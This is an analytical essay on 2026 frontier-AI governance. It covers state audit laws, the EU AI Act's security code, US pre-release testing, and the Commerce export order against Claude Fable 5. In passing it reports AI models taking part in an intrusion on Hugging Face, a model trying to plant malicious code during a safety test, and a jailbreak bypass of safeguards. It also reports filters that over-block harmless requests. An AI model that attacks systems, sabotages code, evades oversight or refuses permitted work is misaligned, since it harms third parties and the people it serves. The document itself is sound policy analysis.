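The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fairly strict rules for the auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result of the audit. The auditor must have experience with people who know about the safety of frontier models. It gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. An auditor could therefore read the caveats on security controls that Anthropic redacted from its Risk Report.

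The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The copy it must send to the state is also redacted, so officials may not learn what the auditor read.

An audit is more likely to catch a fault that lasts longer. Suppose an auditor checks only what is happening on one random day each year. A fault that lasts eleven months, as the missing filters did, has about a 92 per cent chance of being in progress that day. Two weeks of unauthorised use has about a 4 per cent chance, and an intrusion of two and a half days has less than 1 per cent. An auditor who also read old test transcripts would catch much more. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to review its transcripts.

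The larger weakness is the standard the auditor applies. The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act, which mainly requires a company to write a framework and follow it. A company whose framework set weak security standards would pass if it met them. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't formally have to check whether the company has reported every incident.

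In May, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in New York that would address weak promises by companies. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would require the state's office to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028. A good result in an Illinois audit would mean much more if auditors could check companies against standards like these.

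California began instead with the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must certify independent organisations that can test frontier models. CIO Dive describes a companion law, AB 1405, that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March draft of that bill, which banned conflicts of interest and provided for reports of auditors' misconduct.

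These summaries contain no requirement that a developer hire a certified organisation. The two laws seem to create a supply of credible auditors but rely on customers, insurers or other laws, such as Illinois's, to create demand for them. They would therefore have caught none of the lapses of 2026 unless a company had chosen to be audited.

Certification could still help with independence, which is hard to achieve in this field. METR used about $400,000 of model credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI gave METR the credits for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A financial auditor who accepted something similar from a client would have to explain it, although this doesn't make METR's findings wrong.

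### Compulsory security in Europe

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that directly requires a company to protect its model. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also maintain "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.

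A code of practice published in July 2025 explains what "adequate" means. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A signatory to the code must set a security goal stating which attackers its defences are meant to stop. They must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory should expect given what its models can do. The first two groups are close to those in RAND's SL3. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders, so it may already fall short of the code, depending on how strictly the Commission reads "insiders".

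The phrase about expected attackers could matter even more. Anthropic warned about states in its prospectus, so it can hardly tell the Commission that it doesn't expect them to attack. The code doesn't settle whether to read the phrase strictly, which would push companies towards SL4, or leniently, which would allow the present level of security.

The code's security commitment stops applying to a model once somebody publishes the weights of a more capable one. This is sensible, and it means the commitment mainly covers each company's newest models.

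The code's deadlines are much better suited to reporting theft than the American ones. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes cyberattacks and the copying of model weights. It has two days if its model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement.

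The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a serious breach under the code, but the deadline would have made little difference. OpenAI published its first account two days after it noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. The delay came from its failure to notice sooner, which no reporting rule can fix. The reports also go to the authorities, not the victim, who needs the information first. The American state laws don't require a company to warn the organisation its model has broken into either.

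Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, including about security, and can evaluate a model through the developer's interface or by examining its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion, which is 500 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation. The security measure in the earlier example cost $1 billion a year, so a fine on this scale could change a company's decision.

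Just Security wrote in April that neither the Act nor its guidance set any substantive standard for how much a company must reduce its risks, so companies still decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable. This criticism is fair for the rules on a model's behaviour but less so for those on security, where the code identifies attackers and lists measures such as encrypting the weights, limiting access to them and checking staff backgrounds.

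Information requests are a useful but limited start, because they would have shown the Commission only which controls OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had. Anthropic believed that its cyber tests had no internet connection, so an honest answer to a question about isolation would have been wrong. To find the error, the Commission would have had to test the controls itself or send someone who could.

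### Government testing before release

The main federal measure in the United States is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to other trusted partners, down from 90 days according to R&D World. A model is covered if it does well enough on a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the order left the exact definition to the administration.

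The order describes the arrangement as voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't check whether the government has set a sensible threshold. The secrecy is reasonable, though, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them.

The 30 days come before release to partners, which is earlier than public release. For Mythos Preview, the review would have come before the several weeks of private use that preceded the April announcement. A review required only before general release would never have happened, because Anthropic didn't plan a general release.

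Most of the government's technical knowledge of these models is at CAISI, part of NIST. In 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to let it test their models before release. It isn't a regulator, and the companies have worked with it voluntarily.

Testing of this kind would have caught none of the three lapses, because it examines the model, not the company's security. CAISI could find that a model is excellent at breaking into networks without learning that the weights are badly guarded or that a contractor has a working key. A review that also covered the company's defences could reveal much more in the same 30 days. But the testers would need different skills, and under a voluntary programme the company could refuse to show them its network.

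Foreign open-weight models are another gap. In June, R&D World reported that cheap open-weight models did not yet meet the order's threshold. GLM-5.3, released in August, came close to Mythos Preview on one test of cyber skills, and its developer, a company in Beijing, has little reason to voluntarily submit the model to the American government.

### A power to stop a release

A Just Security article proposes that a regulator, either the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency, should be able to test a model before release and block its release if the risk is unacceptable. For the threshold, the article points to California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which it rounds to 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The proposal would use that definition to decide whether companies may sell a model, while California uses it only to decide what they must plan for and report.

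President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump rescinded it. California's SB 1047 would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut a model down, and would have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Critics said that the computing power used in training was a poor proxy for danger, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage developers from publishing models, since they can't shut down copies on other people's machines.

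The proposed pause partly avoids both objections. Its threshold is based on harm instead of computing power, and it applies before release, while the developer still has the only copy. No rule can work for an open-weight model after it has been released.

But a threshold based on harm is much harder to apply than one based on computing power, because a company can count the operations in a training run but nobody can measure in advance how much damage a model will do. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, so a model that materially helped someone carry out one such attack would easily exceed the $1 billion threshold. The proposal doesn't specify how likely such an attack must be to justify a pause, so the regulator would have to decide, and most of the proposal's effect would depend on that decision. If a 1 per cent chance were enough, the regulator might have to pause every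 frontier model since April 2026, but if it required 50 per cent, it might never pause one.

Delay is also a bigger drawback than it used to be. According to one tracker cited by R&D World, the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of the 2026 gap. Defenders would also have to wait, unless the rule let the company give them early access, as Anthropic did with its partners. Foreign developers that don't sell in the United States wouldn't have to wait.

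These burdens seem bearable for a small number of models. A month's delay is short compared with the five months before an open model came close to matching Mythos Preview. But the objection about open-source development is still strong. A company that sells hosted access can satisfy a worried regulator by adding monitoring, while a developer that wants to publish weights has no similar concession to offer. A regulator would therefore probably stop open releases more often than hosted ones.

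### Internal deployment

A check at release comes too late for a model that can do harm earlier. After training, a company tests the model and its staff begin to use it, perhaps for months. Some outside partners may then get access, and general release comes last, if at all. But a thief can steal the weights as soon as training ends, and the model can escape from a test or find flaws in other people's software before release. A new model is worth the most to a thief at this stage, because defenders have had no chance to prepare for it.

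Just Security presents the timing as an advantage. The regulator "only enters when the developer wants to make the model broadly available", so it doesn't interfere with training, testing or refinement. This would protect research, but the rule would not cover any of the tests that reached a real system in 2026. Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview broadly available, so the rule would not have applied to the model that prompted the proposal either.

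The article compares the pause to a stress test for banks. Regulators run those tests on banks already in operation, and examine the whole bank, not only a new product. If lawmakers took the comparison seriously, a regulator would supervise an AI company all year, regardless of what it was about to release.

One of Branch's demands has a similar problem. He wants compulsory evaluation before deployment for models that can carry out cyber operations on their own, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during such an evaluation, and one of the models involved was an internal prototype. His other demands, including cybersecurity standards for the companies and a clear power for the government to intervene, would fit that case better.

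Anthropic's Model 2, which staff used heavily although the company didn't plan to release it, shows where each rule begins to apply.

| Rule | When it first applies | Would it have covered Model 2? |
|---|---|---|
| State reports on a new model | When outsiders get the model to use | No |
| State rules on internal use | During internal use | Yes, through the company's framework and confidential summaries |
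| EU security duty | Mainly for models on the European market | Uncertain |
| US order of June 2026 | Before release to trusted partners | No |
| Just Security's proposed pause | Before broad release | No |
| New York's repealed law | When anyone uses the model, including the company | Yes |

The laws in California, New York and Illinois partly cover internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages the risks of using its own models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of these risks. It can choose a different reasonable schedule on its own in California, but needs the office's agreement in New York.

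These summaries are the best source of information about unreleased models, but the company decides what goes into them. The state gets only a summary, not the assessment, and the public gets neither, because the laws exempt the documents from public records requests. Greg Casar asked Anthropic how often a model acted outside its limits, but a summary doesn't have to include that.

The same laws also have a gap around vendors. Giving a model to another firm mainly for help in developing or evaluating it doesn't count as deployment. Data-labelling firms and cyber evaluators do this work, and several of the lapses of 2026 began with them.

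European law is less clear. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. It also exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. Anthropic used Model 2 for coding and generating data. If that data went into a model on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that Model 2 was essential to a product, but this is open to dispute.

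New York's repealed law would have handled this better than any rule now in force in the United States. It barred large developers from deploying a model, even for their own use, if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban didn't apply to training or evaluation, so it would not have stopped the tests that went wrong, but the law would have required a company to report those tests if they showed an increased risk.

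Just Security also suggests acting before the model exists, by licensing training runs above a certain size and making access to large amounts of computing power depend on a risk assessment. A licence could require a level of security from the first day of training, which would cover internal use without anyone having to define "internal use". The complaint about poor proxies applies here too, since the licence depends on the size of the training run, but it is weaker. A very large training run is a reasonable sign that the weights will be worth stealing, even if it's a poor measure of exactly what the model can do.

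### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. The Associated Press described it that day in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

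An outside auditor with year-round access to a company could find problems that a release check would miss, such as an evaluator's open internet connection or a contractor platform without filters. The board committee could also help, since the leaders who handled OpenAI's 5 July detection didn't know what their staff had seen in May. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can fine a company that hires a lenient auditor or ignores a critical one.

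A state could enforce some of the accord without passing a new law. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so if a company wrote the accord's commitments into its framework, California could seek a penalty when the company broke them. New York could do the same from 1 January 2027. A company that meant to keep the commitments would lose little by including them, so whether the six companies do so will be a fair test of how seriously they take the accord.

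## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

No American law on frontier models lets an official take one off the market, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved that result for two Anthropic models by using its power over exports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It is also the most complete case so far of a government overriding a company's decision about a model it had already released.

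### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), before the launch the company, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

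Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards, and the government heard about it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Politico reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

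At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

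### What the bypass could do

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Commerce didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

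Most of what the public knows about the bypass comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. It also says that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

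Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. The two accounts differ partly because Anthropic was judging what the bypass had already produced, while officials were considering what it might produce next. Officials knew that Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic replies that it set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass only unlocked requests within that margin.

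Anthropic's account serves its own interests, and its first version was again the more favourable one. On 12 June the company mentioned a few minor, already known flaws but did not mention exploit code. Still, its claims are specific enough for a rival to check, and Commerce has published no technical evaluation to compare them with. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it probably didn't exaggerate the flaw to hurt Anthropic, but officials could have misjudged what Amazon had found.

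In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that, when members asked who had done it, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the office Kessler named thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. CAISI may have formed this opinion only after 12 June, or other agencies may have disagreed with it.

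On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the head of the NSA had described Mythos breaking into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. GRC Report's *Anthropic's Shutdown Exposed a New Concentration Risk* notes that neither the NSA nor US Cyber Command has confirmed this. If officials believed even a milder version of the claim, that may also help explain why they acted so quickly.

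### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

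Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The second ground fits the order poorly because the order also covered users in Canada and Britain.

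A bigger difficulty is that customers of a hosted model never receive its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of software as not an export, provided the supplier transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

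Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that Commerce could argue that access gives away some of the technology, because of the risk of distillation. But under the export rules, showing a program's object code (the form that a computer runs) to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The similar possibility of distilling a model is therefore a weak reason to count access as an export.

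Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might count as technology under the rules, which define the term to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but banning every answer to every foreigner would require evidence that Anthropic's filters didn't work. He thinks the government had a plausible legal framework, while the Harvard essay calls the legal backing novel and uncertain.

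The law is much better suited to controlling a model's weights than access to the model, because giving someone the weights gives them the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers. Rozenshtein points out that it could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Who could have stopped the order

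Kessler testified that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to do so. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. An official could therefore cut off a product used worldwide with less formal review than a single shipment might receive.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice procedure in the 2018 Act, whether other available models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. The questions were sensible, but the members could only request answers.

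A court could have set the order aside. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case in early July because Commerce had rescinded the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce could argue that again.

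Kessler seemed to want companies to remember the order against Fable 5. He said they now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process in the President's June order on pre-release testing. The President's order calls the testing voluntary, but a developer that refuses now has to consider what happened to Fable 5. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its next models to a small group of partners on the same day that Lutnick eased the restrictions on Anthropic.

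### The settlement

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Bove puts the number of organisations at more than 100, made up of American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed blocked for four more days, although it had the stronger safeguards. The delay makes sense if the government was relying on knowing who the users were. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

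Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested the filter. The figure applies only to that technique, and an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors use of the model for repeated attempts.

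The company also announced several commitments:

- designated government partners get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them
- Anthropic tells the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- officials see its reports on malicious use before publication
- it provides staff and computing power for joint research
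- it works with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing

Anthropic was already doing some of this. It published no penalty for breaking the commitments and no test for deciding which models "materially advance" the frontier. The promises are useful, but they leave Anthropic and the administration to settle the next dispute privately.

### What the order achieved

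The government made Anthropic stop offering the model within three days of its release, and Anthropic had a specific repair in place 18 days later. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack, but a company can usually keep selling its product during a lawsuit. Anthropic would probably have fixed the bypass without an order, but customers could have used it in the meantime.

If Anthropic's tests are right, though, the order prevented very little harm, because attackers could have done the same things with Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout the shutdown. The settlement gives some support to this view, since Commerce accepted a filter aimed at one technique and is unlikely to have done so if it thought Fable 5's safeguards were weak in general.

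Export law was also a poor tool for this problem because it distinguishes users by nationality, and an American criminal could have exploited the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Anthropic shut Fable 5 down for everyone only because it couldn't check users' nationality. If it had been able to, it could have obeyed the order and kept the model available to Americans with the bypass still open.

Commerce also did not say how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so a strict standard could stop almost any release. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a way to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's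 account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. A government should be wary of adopting a scale from the companies it will judge, but these criteria are reasonable and would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June.

The order also dealt only with the safeguards on hosted access. In July, after the government had approved Mythos 5's return, the model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during an AISI test. The new filter could not have prevented this, because it was for Fable 5 and was meant to stop customers from misusing that model.

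### Customers who relied on one supplier

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and those people lost access to it without notice. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion, as a plaintiff, had reason to describe the harm in strong terms, and it could still use Opus 4.8, but switching models mid-project takes time and can break software that relied on the old one.

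Some customers may not have known that they depended on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig warns that a sales platform or coding tool may send requests to a model automatically, or adopt the newest version as soon as it appears. Buying access through a cloud provider did not protect customers. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

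GRC Report compares this to the risk that banks and their regulators already consider when many firms use the same cloud company. It also mentions reports that the shutdown, ordered on security grounds, cut off Britain's AISI while it was testing the models for safety.

A customer can reduce the risk by keeping a second supplier ready, but another American company could receive the same kind of letter. A customer is safe from a sudden order only if it already has the model's weights. Repeated shutdowns would therefore encourage people to switch to open-weight models, which nobody can monitor.

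Anthropic acknowledged that its repair, a new filter, blocked more of customers' harmless coding requests, which then went to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained about blocked questions on basic biology.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court with another part of the government. Its contract terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and it refused to relax them for the Pentagon. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record justifying these actions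 "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled in opposite ways on them. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in March and again in August, when she found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it.

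A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

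| Government action | What it restricted | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under a military procurement law | Use of Anthropic's products in defence procurement | Judge Lin struck it down in August |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld 2–1 in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
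| Export order of 12 June | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Customer dropped its lawsuit before any ruling |

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. For now, a company can lose Pentagon business because it limits what its model will do. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Other developers will presumably consider this when they set their own restrictions.

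The Pentagon objected that Anthropic's restrictions were too strict, while Commerce acted because it thought they were too easy to get around. These positions can be consistent, since a government may want full use of a model for itself and strict limits on foreigners' use. But the contrast raises the question of whether the administration was looking for reasons to punish the company.

Judge Lin's finding of retaliation supports that suspicion, although it concerned the earlier dispute. Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Other evidence weighs against retaliation. The warning came from Amazon, OpenAI also had to limit a release, and Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. The order looks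 more hasty than retaliatory, but Commerce never had to defend its reasons in court.

Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He wanted that power to be based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism, and the June order had neither.

### The government's say over Mythos access

Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview in April, but in June the administration took over much of that decision for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter of 26 June kept the controls in place for every organisation the administration had not explicitly approved.

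Officials kept some influence after the legal restriction ended. When Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had ended, it said it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more American and international Glasswing partners. A foreign bank that wanted to use the model to find flaws in its software now had to satisfy both Anthropic and the government, and neither had published its criteria.

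## How authority could be divided between companies and the state

Control of dangerous AI involves at least seven decisions, which need not all belong to the same body. Somebody has to set the minimum level of security, check that the company meets it, approve a release, choose the early users, decide what happens to discoveries, order a halt in an emergency, and pay for the arrangement.

Four proposals divide these decisions differently. Under company discretion, companies decide but must disclose what they do. Under licensing, companies own their models but need the government's permission to operate and must accept its inspectors. Under joint protection, intelligence agencies help guard models that companies still own. Under a state project, the government runs a single programme to build the most advanced AI. The advocates leave some decisions open, so a few entries in the table are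 only the most natural reading of a proposal.

| Decision | United States now | European Union now | Company discretion | Licence and inspection | Joint protection | State project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets minimum security | Company | AI Act and its code, in general terms | Company, under a general legal duty | Regulator | Regulator, advised by intelligence agencies | State |
| Verifies security | Company; outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Commission, if it asks | Auditor hired by the company | Resident inspectors | Government specialists and company staff | State |
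| Approves release | Company | Company; Commission can withdraw the model | Company, after a government test | Regulator | Company | State |
| Picks early users | Company, with government influence | Company | Company | Company, within its licence | Company and agencies | State |
| Handles discoveries | Company; with the government on cryptography | Company | Company | Company, under the regulator's rules | Company and agencies | State |
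| Can order a halt | Nobody in general; Commerce through export law | Commission | Nobody outside the company | Regulator | Undecided | State |
| Pays | Company | Company | Company; taxpayers fund testing | Companies, through fees | Companies and taxpayers | Taxpayers |

Even the US government's limited role is split among several departments. A committee chairman explained at a hearing that President Trump's June order told the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War to design the classified test of cyber capability and the scheme for early government access (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). CAISI, which does much of the actual testing, is part of a fourth department, Commerce. The order also has the government work with industry to choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early.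 The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a project that would make the government publish its criteria for choosing them.

### Company discretion with disclosure

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) makes a detailed case for leaving the release decision with companies. The company asks Congress to require large developers to publish safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, protect unreleased weights and report serious incidents. Once CAISI had enough staff, it would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, and if CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

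The best argument for this position is that companies know far more about their models than officials do. Semafor's *View* points out that most knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector and that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. A regulator with a veto but no reliable test would have to guess. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that it lacked the staff and computing power of the companies it tests (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Companies can also act faster. Anthropic closed off the contractors' access to Mythos Preview 90 minutes after hearing about it, which is faster than any agency could have acted.

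The White House broadly agrees. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, warned against overregulation in October (Starks, *National cyber director*, 2026).

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that many of the tests OpenAI's plan relies on don't exist yet, and that CAISI would develop them together with the companies it was measuring. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before the tests were ready, the state laws would lose force before the federal system could work.

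The deadline rule makes this worse because an underfunded agency will miss more deadlines, so Congress could remove most of the check on companies by cutting CAISI's budget. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. OpenAI limits it to deployed models, but one of the models in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype.

Disclosure also does little good if the company's plan is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18 per cent. The criteria are demanding, and a company may take precautions it hasn't written down, but nobody can hold it to them.

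Some companies have moved away from this position. Arnold writes that Dario Amodei proposed compulsory transparency in 2025 as a compromise that would leave developers free to innovate. By June 2026, Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

### Private ownership under licence and inspection

On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups argue that under voluntary transparency, companies disclose only what they choose to.

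Proposals for dividing this authority differ widely. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, wants every AI company to hold a public charter, modelled on the licensing of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, and charter fees would fund the authority. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the plan because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before they do business.

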